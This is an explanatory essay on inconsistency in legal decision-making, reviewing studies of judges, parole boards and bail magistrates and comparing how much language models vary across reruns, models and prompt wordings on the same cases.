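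A later audit, *Sentence Decisionmaking* (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 1981), avoided this problem by asking judges how long each offender should actually serve. In 1979, interviewers visited 264 federal judges across the country and asked them to sentence 16 imaginary offenders. Each description gave seven facts, including the crime (bank robbery or fraud), the offender's age and criminal record, and the amount of money involved. The main analysis covers 208 of the judges and divides the variation in prison terms as follows.

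| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Facts of the case | 45% |
| Judges' overall severity | 21% |
| Judges' different reactions to particular facts | 23% |
| Everything else | 11% |

The second row is level noise and the third is pattern noise. About half of the pattern noise came from disagreement about how much more severely to punish robbery than fraud. The last row includes any occasion noise, which can't be separated out because no judge saw a case twice.

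The average prison term was seven years. The study's figures imply level noise of about 2.7 years and pattern noise of about 2.8 years, so differences in judges' overall severity mattered more than the 1974 rankings suggest.

Judges also disagreed about what a sentence was for. Interviewers asked each judge about four of their sentences and had them name the main aim of each, such as deterring others or rehabilitating the offender. At most 55% of judges named the same aim in any one case. Judges who aimed to keep the offender away from the public tended to give longer terms, and those who aimed to rehabilitate tended to give shorter ones. However, they named their aims after sentencing, so some may have picked an aim to fit the term they had given.

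The design probably affected the shares in the table. The imaginary offenders had either no arrests or twelve, and had taken either less than $1,000 or more than $100,000. Such sharp contrasts increase the share of variation that comes from the facts, so the judges' share might be larger among similar ordinary cases. But the descriptions gave only seven facts, and judges may have imagined the rest differently, which would increase their share.

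### Binding guidelines

Marvin Frankel, a federal judge who helped organise the 1974 experiment, had called judges' sentencing powers "terrifying and intolerable" in a country that professed to follow the rule of law. According to Fischman, studies of disparity were a major motivation for the guidelines that followed. Liberals who wanted equal treatment and conservatives who thought judges too lenient both supported the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984, which created a commission to write the guidelines.

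The guidelines use a grid of 258 boxes. The judge follows detailed rules to score the seriousness of the offence, which determines the row, and the offender's criminal history, which determines the column. The box where they meet gives a sentencing range, such as 100 to 125 months, whose top is about 25% above its bottom. Until 2005, a judge could leave that range only if the case had features the guidelines did not adequately account for, or if the prosecutor asked for a lower sentence because the defendant had helped prosecute someone else.

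Anderson, Kling and Stith measured how much sentences depended on the judge, using 77,201 cases from 26 federal court offices between 1981 and 1993. They checked that judges in the same office received a similar mix of offences, and asked court clerks how they assigned cases. Some clerks drew judges' names from a deck of cards, sometimes shuffled in the dark to prevent tampering. They counted acquittals and dismissals as sentences of zero, because courts assign cases at random before anyone knows which will end in conviction.

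The average gap between two judges in the same office fell from 17% of the average sentence (4.9 months) in 1986–87 to 11% (3.9 months) in 1988–93. The fall in months was proportionally smaller because sentences were getting longer. These figures exclude differences that would arise by chance. Without that correction, the gap for 1986–87 was about 31%.

The guidelines may not have caused the whole decline. On the same scale, the estimate for 1984–85 is about 21%, so the gap was probably already narrowing before the guidelines took effect. The comparison also does not account for parole, which had previously reduced some of the differences in time served.

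Yang (2013), in *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, reports that Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback found a similar decline. The judge accounted for 2.3% of the variation in sentences in 1984–85 and 1.2% in 1994–95. Even a small share can mean a difference of months between judges, because sentences vary widely with the crime. If sentences have a standard deviation of 50 months, a 2.3% share means that judges' averages have a standard deviation of nearly 8 months.

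Both studies compare judges' averages, so neither can show whether the guidelines reduced pattern noise. Even for level noise, estimates from the audits and the court records differ widely. The 1981 figures imply that two judges' averages would typically differ by about three years, or roughly 40% of the average sentence, compared with 17% in the courts. One reason is that the audit compared judges nationwide, including southern judges, who were noticeably more severe. Another may be that judges are freer to follow their own views when they sentence imaginary offenders and have no plea agreement to take into account.

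### After *Booker*

In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court held that the mandatory guidelines violated the right to a jury trial, and made them advisory. Two rulings in 2007 gave judges more freedom. *Gall* required appeals courts to defer to trial judges even when a sentence fell outside the guideline range, and *Kimbrough* allowed judges to depart from the range because they disagreed with the policy behind it.

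The first evidence on the effects of *Booker* came from ten judges in Boston. As Yang summarises it, the legal scholar Ryan Scott found that the judge's influence on sentence length almost doubled after the decision. In cases without a mandatory minimum sentence, the average gap between lenient and harsh judges' sentences grew to more than two years. Some judges went below the guideline range about as often as before, in around 16% of cases, while others did so in as many as 53%. The study covered only one courthouse, so it could not establish what had happened nationally.

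Yang linked more than 600,000 defendants sentenced between 2000 and 2009 to their judges, and relied on the random assignment of cases within each courthouse. Before *Booker*, a judge one standard deviation harsher than average gave sentences 2.6 months longer. After the 2007 rulings, the difference was 5.3 months. If judges' averages follow a bell curve, two randomly chosen judges would have differed on average by about 2.9 months in the first period and 6.0 in the second.

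The increase from the 4.9 months that Anderson and colleagues found before the guidelines to six months does not show that judges had become less consistent than they were in 1986. The two studies cover different courts and use different statistical methods, and sentences had grown longer in the meantime. Yang's before-and-after comparison is more reliable because it uses one method throughout. These estimates come from a working paper. The published version, *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (Yang, 2014), covers fewer defendants, almost 400,000, so its estimates may differ.

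The U.S. Sentencing Commission also concluded in a 2012 report that sentences increasingly depended on the judge. Yang considers that evidence only suggestive because the Commission did not adjust for differences between judges' caseloads and included districts that may not assign cases at random.

The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Intra-City Differences in Federal Sentencing Practices* (2019) uses a more careful measure. It calculates how far each judge's sentences are, on average, above or below the bottom of the guideline range, and compares that figure with the average for the judge's city. This adjusts for many differences in the seriousness of cases. However, the range depends on the judge's findings about the facts. If one judge finds that a defendant sold a smaller quantity of drugs than another judge would have found, the whole range moves down, and the measure does not capture the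 first judge's leniency.

TRAC's *Surprising Judge-to-Judge Variations* analysed hundreds of thousands of federal sentencing records and, according to Yang, found statistically significant, unexplained differences between judges in just over half of the courthouses it studied. The other courthouses may have had more consistent judges, or too few cases for TRAC to detect differences.

Most judges preferred the advisory system despite the wider spread in sentences. In a 2010 survey of federal trial judges, 75% said it best achieved the purposes of sentencing, and 3% preferred the mandatory guidelines. In 1987 Stephen Trott, then a senior Justice Department official, urged the Commission to leave judges little discretion. Seven years later he was a judge and had changed his mind, writing that "the cure is worse than the disease".

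### Did discretion move to prosecutors?

Binding guidelines restricted judges but left prosecutors free to choose the charges. Suppose one prosecutor charges a defendant with a crime that carries a ten-year minimum sentence, while a colleague would have chosen a charge with a five-year minimum. If every judge imposes the minimum, the judges agree perfectly, but the defendant's sentence still differs by five years depending on which prosecutor handles the case.

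Random assignment gives each judge a similar mix of strict and lenient prosecutors, so a study that compares judges cannot detect differences between prosecutors. The fall from 17% to 11% therefore does not measure how much more predictable the whole process became.

Prosecutors gained influence over some sentences. From the mid-1980s, Congress passed a series of mandatory minimum sentences, including for nearly all drug offences. A judge could go below a minimum for a defendant's cooperation only if the prosecutor asked. Reductions for cooperation rose from less than 5% of cases in 1989 to nearly 20% in the mid-1990s. The prosecution and defence could also agree on facts that determined the guideline range, such as the amount of money stolen. In a survey cited by Anderson and colleagues, chief probation officers in two-thirds of the districts that replied said that guilty pleas often came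 with such agreements.

Yang found that prosecutors' use of mandatory minimums was a prominent source of disparity after *Booker* as well. These studies make it likely that some discretion moved from judges to prosecutors, but none of them compares prosecutors' inconsistency before and after the guidelines, so we can't tell how much this shift offset the reduction in disparity between judges.

### Parole decisions and meal breaks

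The best-known evidence of occasion noise in criminal justice comes from Israeli parole boards. *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) examined 1,112 parole rulings by eight judges. The share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% at the start of a session to almost zero by the end, then returned to about 65% after a meal break.

Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked Factors in the Analysis of Parole Decisions*, found that the boards heard cases in an order related to their merits. The boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and usually heard prisoners without lawyers last. Those prisoners succeeded about 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners with lawyers. The boards would therefore have refused more requests towards the end of a session even if hunger and fatigue had not affected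 them.

Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained after they took legal representation into account. Representation alone would produce a fall from about 35% to 15%, much smaller than the observed fall from 65% to almost nothing. But other features of the schedule could add to it. *The Irrational Hungry Judge Effect Revisited* (Glöckner, 2016) pointed out that favourable rulings took longer than refusals. If judges avoid starting a long case just before a break, the last cases in a session will mostly be quick refusals. Breaks may affect judges, but the observed fall does not reliably show how much. A board could estimate the effect by randomising the order of its cases.

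### Magistrates in Houston

*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines whether judges follow simple rules and whether they follow the same ones, whereas much bail research examines whether judges predict missed court dates as well as a statistical model could. The study covers 22,361 bail hearings in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, between 2020 and early 2025. In each case, one of 21 magistrates decided whether to release someone accused of a minor crime on a personal bond, which is a promise to return to court. The magistrates refused in 82.5% of cases and required a secured bond, which normally means paying money before release.

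Manchanda and colleagues described each magistrate's decisions with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about matters such as age, earlier warrants and pending charges. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, a tree at most five questions deep matched at least 85% of that magistrate's decisions.

That result looks stronger than it is. For each magistrate, the researchers first built a set of nearly equally good trees and dropped every case that all of that magistrate's trees got wrong, about 18% of the total. If a tree is right in 75 of 100 cases and 18 of its 25 mistakes are dropped, its accuracy rises to 75 out of 82, or 91%, although the magistrate is no more predictable. Before the cases were dropped, the best trees' accuracy ranged from about 60% to 99%.

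Always guessing "refuse" would also be right in 82.5% of all cases, so the researchers calculated balanced accuracy, which averages a tree's accuracy on grants with its accuracy on refusals. Always guessing "refuse" would score only 50% on this measure. The tree for one magistrate scored 93%, so its accuracy did not come just from predicting refusals.

To compare magistrates with one another, the researchers needed similar cases, since no two magistrates had decided the same one. They started with a case decided by one magistrate and measured its distance from others. In outline, the distance between cases x and y is

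distance = √(w₁(x₁ − y₁)² + w₂(x₂ − y₂)² + …)

where each term compares one recorded fact, after putting all the facts on a common scale. Facts that seemed to matter most, such as the type of offence and the defendant's age, received larger weights. The researchers then picked one close match from the same magistrate's cases and one from a second magistrate's. They repeated this about 1,000 times for each pair of magistrates.

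Magistrates reached the same result as in their own similar cases 76% of the time, but matched another magistrate's result only about 55% of the time. Manchanda and colleagues describe 55% as close to random guessing, which they put at 50%. They do not explain that benchmark, and it does not fit the full set of cases. If two cases were picked at random and each had an 82.5% chance of refusal, the results would match in

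0.825² + 0.175² = 71%

of pairs. Similar cases should match more often than that, not less.

The benchmark would make sense if the starting cases were half grants and half refusals, because chance agreement would then be 0.5 × 0.175 + 0.5 × 0.825 = 50%. The researchers balanced grants and refusals elsewhere in the study but do not say they did so here. Magistrates with small caseloads may instead have granted more often, which could also explain the benchmark because each pair counted equally however many cases the two had decided. In either case, the 55% would describe a selected set of comparisons, so it should not be taken to mean that two Houston magistrates would disagree on 45% of ordinary cases.

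The difference between 76% and 55% is more informative, because both figures start from the same cases. It suggests that decisions on similar cases vary more between magistrates than within one magistrate's caseload. Part of the difference could still arise because cases matched between magistrates were less alike than cases matched within one caseload, since the magistrates did not see identical mixes of cases. A program that tried to identify the magistrate from the facts of a case scored 12.7%, compared with 4.8% for guessing.

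The study also reports that two magistrates disagree in 94% of cases involving defendants aged 24 or younger. That figure comes from comparing the predictions of the magistrates' decision trees, not their real decisions, so it suggests cases to examine in a noise audit but does not measure how often the magistrates actually disagree.

### When missing facts look like inconsistency

Matching can use only the facts in the database. Manchanda and colleagues read the magistrates' written reasons in 100 of the cases that no good tree could explain and found missing or wrong data in all 100. Some forms had both types of bond ticked. In one case, the defendant had missed court because he was in custody elsewhere, which the county's records did not show.

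Two charges of assaulting a family member were the same class of offence and looked alike in the database. The magistrate granted a personal bond to a defendant who had threatened a woman and slammed a car door on her ankle, but refused one to a defendant who had repeatedly punched his wife and hit their three-month-old child. A comparison based only on the database would make these decisions look inconsistent. For the same reason, the 24% rate at which magistrates departed from their own earlier result in similar cases does not measure occasion noise.

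However, the review does not show that every unexplained decision was justified. The researchers did not read a comparable sample of cases that the trees had explained. If magistrates mention a distinctive detail in most cases, finding one in the unexplained cases reveals little. A written reason also cannot show whether another magistrate would have given the detail as much weight. The county could test this with a noise audit that used the complete files, including the police account and both sides' arguments.

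## How much do AI systems vary on the same cases?

A language model is easier to audit than a judge because researchers can give it the same complete file hundreds of times. When researchers have asked judges and models the same legal question, repeated runs of a model have usually agreed more often than the judges did. In one experiment, two recent models gave the same answer on every run. But agreement can fall sharply when researchers switch to another model or reword the question.

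### Three kinds of noise in an AI system

A run is one decision by an AI system on one file, using a particular model version, prompt (the instructions it receives) and settings. Level, pattern and occasion noise all have counterparts in AI:

| Kind of noise | Counterpart in AI |
|---|---|
| Level | One model, vendor or version grants more claims than another |
| Pattern | A change of model or prompt makes some cases more likely to succeed and others less |
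| Occasion | Two runs with the same model, prompt and settings differ |

In *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, Rizner asked five AI systems whether a company should break a contract when it has a better offer and can fully compensate the other side. OpenAI's GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, Google's Gemini Pro 71.3% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9% of the time. Because GPT-5 always gave the same answer, it must have disagreed with Claude in 96.1% of cases, so Fischman's minimum and maximum coincide. Every system correctly calculated the price at which breaking the contract would pay, so arithmetic errors don't explain the differences. Rizner works for Filevine, a legal software company. The study tested business advice, so the size of the gap may not carry over to adjudication.

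In the same study, the effect of a prompt depended on the model. Telling the systems to act as the client's attorney raised Claude Opus 4.1's rate by 24.4 percentage points, lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 21.0 and left GPT-5's at 100%. The gap between Claude and Gemini shrank from 67 points to 22. An agency therefore cannot measure a model's severity once and rely on the result after rewriting the prompt.

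If an agency uses one model, one version and one prompt for every claim, claimants face only the variation between runs. The agency's choice of model may still determine the outcome of many claims, but that choice applies to every claimant. Differences between models and prompts become noise if offices buy different products, staff write their own prompts, or the vendor replaces the model halfway through the year.

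### What temperature zero does

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software then draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the likeliest token. With only two candidates, such as "grant" and "refuse", the effect is

odds at temperature T = (odds at temperature 1)^(1/T)

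Suppose that at a temperature of 1, "grant" has a probability of 60% on some file, or odds of 1.5 to 1. Two runs would then disagree 48% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, the odds rise to 2.25 to 1 and the probability to 69%, so two runs would disagree 43% of the time. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability approaches 100%, and every run grants the claim.

Setting the temperature to zero removes the occasion noise, but the claim is still a close call. Suppose a small change to the prompt lowers the probability of "grant" from 60% to 45%. Out of every 100 runs, grants would fall from about 60 to about 45 at a temperature of 1, and from 100 to none at a temperature of zero. In close cases, temperature zero can therefore make the outcome depend entirely on the wording, yet the system will look perfectly consistent to anyone who tests only one prompt. Temperature zero also doesn't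 make two different models agree.

Temperature zero does not always remove occasion noise. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, gave hypothetical disputes to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 and asked which party should win. According to Posner and Saran's summary in *Silicon Formalism* (2026), the models often contradicted themselves on identical questions at temperature zero, and some were unstable on up to half of them. One likely cause is that computers processing many requests together can round the same calculation slightly differently each time, which is enough to change a close choice.

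The figure of one half is a share of questions, so it is not comparable with the rate at which two judges disagree. The more often researchers repeat a question, the more likely they are to see the answer change and call the question unstable. If a model favours the plaintiff with a probability of 95%, two runs would disagree less than 10% of the time, but twenty runs would include at least one change of answer about 64% of the time.

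### Repeated runs compared with judges

Two experiments allow a more direct comparison, because federal judges and a model decided the same case. *Judge AI*, the earlier of the two (Posner and Saran, 2026), used an appeal by a military commander whom a tribunal had convicted of aiding war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. The legal question was whether the commander's help had to be specifically directed at the crimes. The case had four versions, in which the defendant was either remorseful or contemptuous of the tribunal, and an earlier ruling supported either upholding or reversing the conviction.

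Other researchers had already presented the case to 31 federal judges, each of whom saw one version. Posner and Saran gave each version to GPT-4o 25 times at a temperature of 0.7. Their published results imply the following figures.

| Defendant | Earlier ruling supports | Judges who upheld | GPT-4o runs that upheld | Two judges disagree | Two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remorseful | Upholding | 40% | 100% | 53% | 0% |
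| Contemptuous | Upholding | 100% | 96% | 0% | 8% |
| Remorseful | Reversing | 83% | 80% | 33% | 33% |
| Contemptuous | Reversing | 88% | 72% | 25% | 42% |

On average, two judges would disagree 28% of the time and two runs of GPT-4o 21% of the time. The difference comes entirely from the first version, and in two of the others the runs disagreed more than the judges did. The judges' figures are very imprecise because each version had only about eight judges. The comparison also favours the model, because the judges' 28% includes all three kinds of noise while GPT-4o's 21% includes only occasion noise.

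GPT-4o worked from slightly different material from the judges. The trial judgment alone was too long for the model to process at once, so Posner and Saran first had GPT-4o summarise it and the earlier ruling. They suspect that summaries can remove subtle details about the defendant. An agency that shortens long files before an AI system reads them adds another possible source of variation.

The later experiment, *Silicon Formalism*, concerned a car accident. A passenger had won $750,000 for pain and similar harm, and the judge had to choose between the law of Kansas, which capped such damages at $250,000, and the law of Nebraska, which had no cap. In a Wyoming court, a clear rule required the judge to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. A South Dakota court had to use the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which *Silicon Formalism*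 took to be the state where both people lived. Combining the two courts, two accident locations and two ways of making one party more sympathetic gave eight versions of the case.

Posner and Saran ran GPT-5 25 times on each version at its fixed temperature of 1. All 200 runs gave the answer that the designers considered correct, so no two runs on the same version disagreed. The 61 federal judges in the original experiment chose that answer 52% of the time. Among the 48 who had one of the South Dakota versions, two judges with the same version would have disagreed about 44% of the time.

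Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota law allows only one answer, so some of the judges' supposed errors may be legitimate uses of discretion. It is also disputed whether following the formal law so strictly is good judging. Neither point changes the finding that judges often disagreed with one another, while GPT-5's answers were entirely consistent.

On the same accident case, GPT-4o chose the expected answer in 90% of runs. All 21 of its errors were in the South Dakota versions in which both people had lived in Kansas. It erred in 21 of the 50 runs of those versions, close to a coin toss. In 12 of the 21, it made a mistake that was also common among the judges: it based its answer on where the two people lived after the accident rather than at the time of it. An agency auditing a model should therefore report disagreement for each file, because a low overall rate may hide a few files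 on which the model's answer is nearly random.

One appeal and one car accident are a narrow basis for a general conclusion. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with members of the public and legal professionals, including judges. In six experiments that used short fictional cases and produced about 50,000 decisions, the models varied far less than the people did.

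This is the broadest evidence that models are less noisy, but it depends on holding the instructions fixed. Katz and Zamir found that models told to follow the law largely ignored considerations of justice, and models told to decide by what was just disregarded legal rules. People balanced the two. If half the staff in an office asked a model for a legal answer and half asked for a just one, they could therefore get very inconsistent results, even if the model hardly varied under either instruction.

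OpenAI's GPT-6 series, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 have replaced all these models. The newer models may be more stable, just as GPT-5 was more stable than GPT-4o.

### Why reruns are not a panel of judges

The 200 runs of GPT-5 differ only in their random draws, so they are not a larger group of decision-makers than the 61 judges. The legal scholar Jonathan Choi has made this criticism, and Posner and Saran accept it.

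It matters for how far a result generalises. Suppose researchers want to estimate how often AI models in general would uphold a conviction. If they test m models with n runs each, the squared standard error of their estimate is roughly

variance between models / m + variance between runs / (m × n)

Suppose the models' true rates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and single runs of the same model have a standard deviation of 45 points. With 200 runs of one model, the standard error is about 20 points, almost all of it from the choice of model. Another thousand runs of that model would hardly reduce it. Spreading the 200 runs over ten models would reduce the standard error to about 7 points.

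Even ten models are not as good as ten independent judges, because companies train their models on much of the same text and by similar methods. The models may therefore share mistakes, which would make the formula's estimate look more precise than it is.

Many runs of GPT-5 are the right test for an agency that plans to use only that model. They show how GPT-5 behaves with the prompt used in the test, but not how the next version will behave.

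### Different models on the same file

When Posner and Saran gave the war-crimes appeal to other models, the results depended heavily on which model they used. At a temperature of 1, GPT-4.1's rate of upholding the conviction differed from the judges' rate by an average of 7 percentage points across the four versions of the case, while Gemini 3 Pro's differed by 58. Both models had read the full documents. Their rates were therefore at least 51 points apart on average, so they would disagree on at least 51% of decisions, compared with about 28% for two judges. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro are an extreme pair, so this does not show that models typically disagree more than judges, but an agency choosing between these two would have faced a bigger difference than a defendant usually faces between two judges.

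Testing each model's accuracy first would not necessarily prevent this, because two models can be equally accurate and still disagree about individual people. Researchers call this model multiplicity. It happens because many models can fit the same training data about equally well. Small differences in training, such as the order of the examples or the random numbers used at the start, can produce different models, which are most likely to disagree on cases that the data don't settle.

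The possible disagreement depends on the accuracy. When a decision has two possible results and one of them is correct, two models disagree only if exactly one of them is wrong. If both have the same accuracy, then

disagreement ≤ 2 × (1 − accuracy)

Two models that are each right on 90% of claims could disagree on up to 20% of them if they make their errors on different claims. In an agency with 10,000 claims, the choice of model could change the result for up to 2,000 people, even though both models had the same test score.

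The accident case is an example, although with two weak models. GPT-4.1 and Meta's Llama 4 Scout both chose the expected answer in 50% of runs. GPT-4.1 was right in every South Dakota run and wrong in every Wyoming run, as if it always applied the law of the state where both people lived. Llama 4 Scout did about equally well in the two courts and tended to avoid the damages cap. If Llama 4 Scout were right half the time in each court, the two models would disagree in half of all cases.

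Going by the same results, a Wyoming court whose vendor replaced GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 would have got the opposite answer in every version of this case, while a South Dakota court would have seen no change. This is pattern noise between two models from one company, and a test using only South Dakota cases would have missed it.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which come from different companies, agreed on every version of the accident case. The other models chose the expected answer less often: Gemini 2.5 Pro in 92% of runs, OpenAI's o4-mini in 79% and Llama 4 Maverick in 75%. Better models may agree more when a question has a clear legal answer, since two models that are always right cannot disagree.

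Contracts provide similar evidence. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) removed a term from real contracts and asked people and several language models to predict what it had said. Members of the public were right about half the time, experienced lawyers 59% of the time and the models 88% of the time. Different models with different prompts kept giving the same answer. The models were nearly always right when the missing term was commercially normal, but only about 60% of the time when it was unusual. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about how such deals work. In unusual cases, these shared expectations can lead models to agree on the same wrong answer.

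### Disability assessors in Poland

Disability assessments are less likely to have one clear answer. In Poland, boards must decide whether a person needs constant or long-term help because of a limited ability to live independently. In *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency*, Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues (2026) put this question to 18 physicians and 17 psychologists, using fictional descriptions of people with conditions such as autism, ADHD and dyslexia. They also put it to seven models, running each three times at its default temperature. The models were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6-27B.

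| | Average number granted support, out of ten cases | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| Physicians | 3.7 | 2.0 |
| Psychologists | 5.4 | 2.2 |

Here the models' totals were more spread out than those of either profession, and more than those of all 35 experts combined, whose standard deviation was about 2.2. Part of the models' spread may come from differences between runs of the same model, but Wodziński and colleagues do not report how often a model reversed its own answer. With so few models and experts, the difference in spread could also be due to chance.

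The physicians and psychologists rated people's functioning similarly but granted support at different rates, apparently because they understood "basic life needs" differently. Most physicians thought mainly of physical needs and self-care, such as eating and dressing, while most psychologists included emotional and social needs. Most of the models defined the term as the physicians did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned communication needs in its definition, but it did not grant support more often as a result. An agency that used several of these models to get a range of opinions might therefore get little of the psychologists' view.

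Wodziński and colleagues also looked for inconsistency within each assessor's answers. Human assessors and models both rated each person's functioning on a five-point scale before deciding about support. The ratings were not significantly related to the number of people granted support in either group, and the researchers conclude that both groups decided inconsistently.

That conclusion may be too strong. The test appears to compare assessors' overall ratings with their total numbers of grants. It could show no relationship even if every assessor granted support only to the people they had rated lowest, as long as some assessors used higher cutoffs than others. A better test would check whether the people each assessor rated lower were more likely to get support than the others that assessor rated.

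The researchers also tested two changes that should not matter. They moved the negative information to the start of some descriptions, and paired others with photographs of the same person looking either distressed or calm. Neither change had a significant effect on the experts or the models, though the changes may have been too subtle.

### Rewording the question

Rewording a question can change a model's answer even when the meaning stays the same. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Prompting from the bench* with 138 short insurance disputes. In a typical one, a contractor whose policy covers "landscaping" installs a trampoline, a child gets hurt, and the question is whether the policy covers the claim. They asked each question in nine ways. Some changes were trivial, such as replacing "yes or no" with "no or yes" or swapping the order of two options. Others turned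 the question around, for example by asking whether the model disagreed that the contractor was not covered.

Purushothama and colleagues tested GPT-4 and 14 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Small changes in format could lead to very different conclusions. The researchers point out that somebody with an interest in the outcome could therefore choose the wording that gives the answer they want. Answers also varied with the model's family and size. At best, the models' answers were moderately correlated with those of 1,338 people who considered the same disputes.

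Some of this instability would matter less in practice. A model that fails on a double negative may have misread the question, as many people would, and an agency can avoid double negatives. Changing the order of "yes" and "no" is a fairer test, because the order should not change a careful person's answer. The human participants did not answer all nine forms, so we can't tell from the study whether people would have been steadier. The study also tested GPT-4, which is several generations old.

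Purushothama and colleagues describe a related test by Choi, who generated 2,000 rewordings of each of five legal questions and found that several models' answers depended considerably on the phrasing. Choi's test examines those five questions thoroughly, and the nine fixed forms show that the problem extends to many more questions.

Changing the task in a prompt can have more complicated effects than rewording the prompt. When Posner and Saran told GPT-4o to take sympathy into account in the war-crimes appeal, the defendant's character still had no measurable effect, and the earlier ruling no longer had one either. When they asked GPT-4o to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar, the earlier ruling mattered more than before, and the defendant's character began to matter too. These changes in which facts affected the outcome are pattern noise, which a comparison of average rates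 could easily miss.

GPT-5 was more stable in the accident case. Posner and Saran told it that it was in an experiment and listed the facts they had varied, and it still gave the expected answer in every run. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one alternative prompt on one legal question. A fair test would use several wordings as well as several runs.

### Ranking people by need

Some agencies have to rank people rather than say yes or no to each. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) used the answers that homeless people in St. Louis had given to official questionnaires about their health, housing history and other needs. They repeatedly asked a model which of two households should have priority for more intensive housing support. They built a complete ranking from the model's choices, then repeated the whole process with the same model.

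The two rankings had little in common. The table shows their rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Group | Households | Llama-3-8B | DeepSeek 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 325 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Families | 698 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Young people | 561 | 0.20 | 0.03 |

A young person near the top of DeepSeek's first ranking could have been almost anywhere in its second. The rankings also had little or no relationship to the official questionnaire scores.

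The model's random draws may not explain all of the difference between rankings. To save time, the researchers compared only about 40% of the possible pairs, chosen at random. If each ranking used a different selection, some of the difference comes from the selection. The models were also small, even by the standards of 2025, because the researchers could not send confidential records to the companies that run larger models. The results are a strong warning against using small models this way, but they do not show how a leading model would perform.

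Pokharel and colleagues could use larger models for a second task because its data were public. They gave eight models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B, ten pairs of households and asked about each pair ten times. This time each model usually gave the same answer for the same pair, so occasion noise was low, but the differences between models were large. When the prompt contained only the predicted risk that each household would become homeless again, GPT-3.5-turbo gave the place to the household at higher risk 94% of the time, while the other seven models favoured the household at lower risk. An agency that checked only whether each model repeated its own answers would have missed this disagreement.

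## Does less variation mean better decisions?

More consistent decisions treat similar people more alike, but they are more accurate only if the shared answer is right more often than the varied answers it replaces. Consistency can also make appeals less useful, because a second decision-maker who relies on the same system will repeat its mistakes. The argument for using AI to reduce inconsistency usually has four steps, and Sunstein makes a version of it for government agencies:

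1. Adjudicators often decide the same case differently.
2. These differences are unjust, mistaken or both.
3. An AI system would give more consistent answers.
4. Using it would therefore improve decisions.

There is strong evidence that adjudicators disagree in asylum, disability benefits and sentencing cases. An AI system will probably be more consistent if an agency fixes the model, version and prompt, though some variation can remain. When Posner and Saran repeated their 100 runs of the war-crimes appeal with the same seeds (numbers meant to make a model's random draws repeatable), 24 outcomes changed. Most of the dispute is about whether disagreement is bad and whether removing it makes decisions better.

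### Why consistency matters

Ramji-Nogales and colleagues quote US Attorney General Robert Jackson, who told Congress in 1940 that it was "repugnant to one's sense of justice" for a judgment to depend largely on the judge's personality. This objection applies even when the law leaves the result open. Two judges can then decide the same case differently without either making a mistake, but no fact about the case can justify the bad luck of a person who loses before one and would have won before the other.

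Sunstein (2025) points out in *Noisy Law* that inconsistency also makes the law hard to predict. In Miami, one judge granted 5% of Colombian asylum claims and another granted 88%, so a lawyer could not have told a Colombian client much about the chance of asylum without knowing which judge would hear the case.

The argument about accuracy is that errors in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling out. Suppose an office wrongly refuses ten applications and wrongly grants ten others. Its grant rate is right, but it has made twenty mistakes. In the University of Chicago podcast *Big Brains*, Sunstein gives the example of a hospital where optimistic doctors send sick patients home and pessimistic doctors order needless tests. The tests waste money and don't help the patients who were sent home.

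Defining noise as "unwanted" variation does not settle which judges should change. *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the book *Noise*, asks why a lenient judge should count as noisy and an average one should not. The formula for noise counts both strict and lenient judges as departures from the average, but the average has no special legal authority. Bringing every judge to the average would make them consistent, but it would make them more accurate only if the average was about right.

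Equal treatment can conflict with accuracy. Suppose two people have equally strong asylum claims and the law requires granting both. A generous judge grants one, and a strict judge wrongly refuses the other. A system that refuses both treats the two people equally, but it adds a second wrongful refusal and helps nobody.

### The case for tolerating some disagreement

Legomsky responded to *Refugee Roulette* by arguing that a legal system must sometimes tolerate unequal justice because the available remedies would do more harm. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Repairing the U.S. asylum system* (2008), he feared that politicians would damage adjudicators' independence by trying to rein them in, possibly by firing those whom officials considered outliers.

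Taylor (2008), in *Refugee Roulette in an Administrative Law Context*, explains why this problem is hard to avoid. Agency adjudicators usually work for the agency whose cases they decide. Supervision helps the agency keep its policy consistent and its decisions accurate, but it also lets the agency, an interested party, influence the results.

AI could make it easier for an agency to push decisions toward refusal. The agency has to pressure or replace human judges one at a time, but it could change every decision at once by rewriting the instructions for a single model. But a law could require the agency to publish those instructions and let outsiders test each change, which would be much harder to do with informal pressure on judges.

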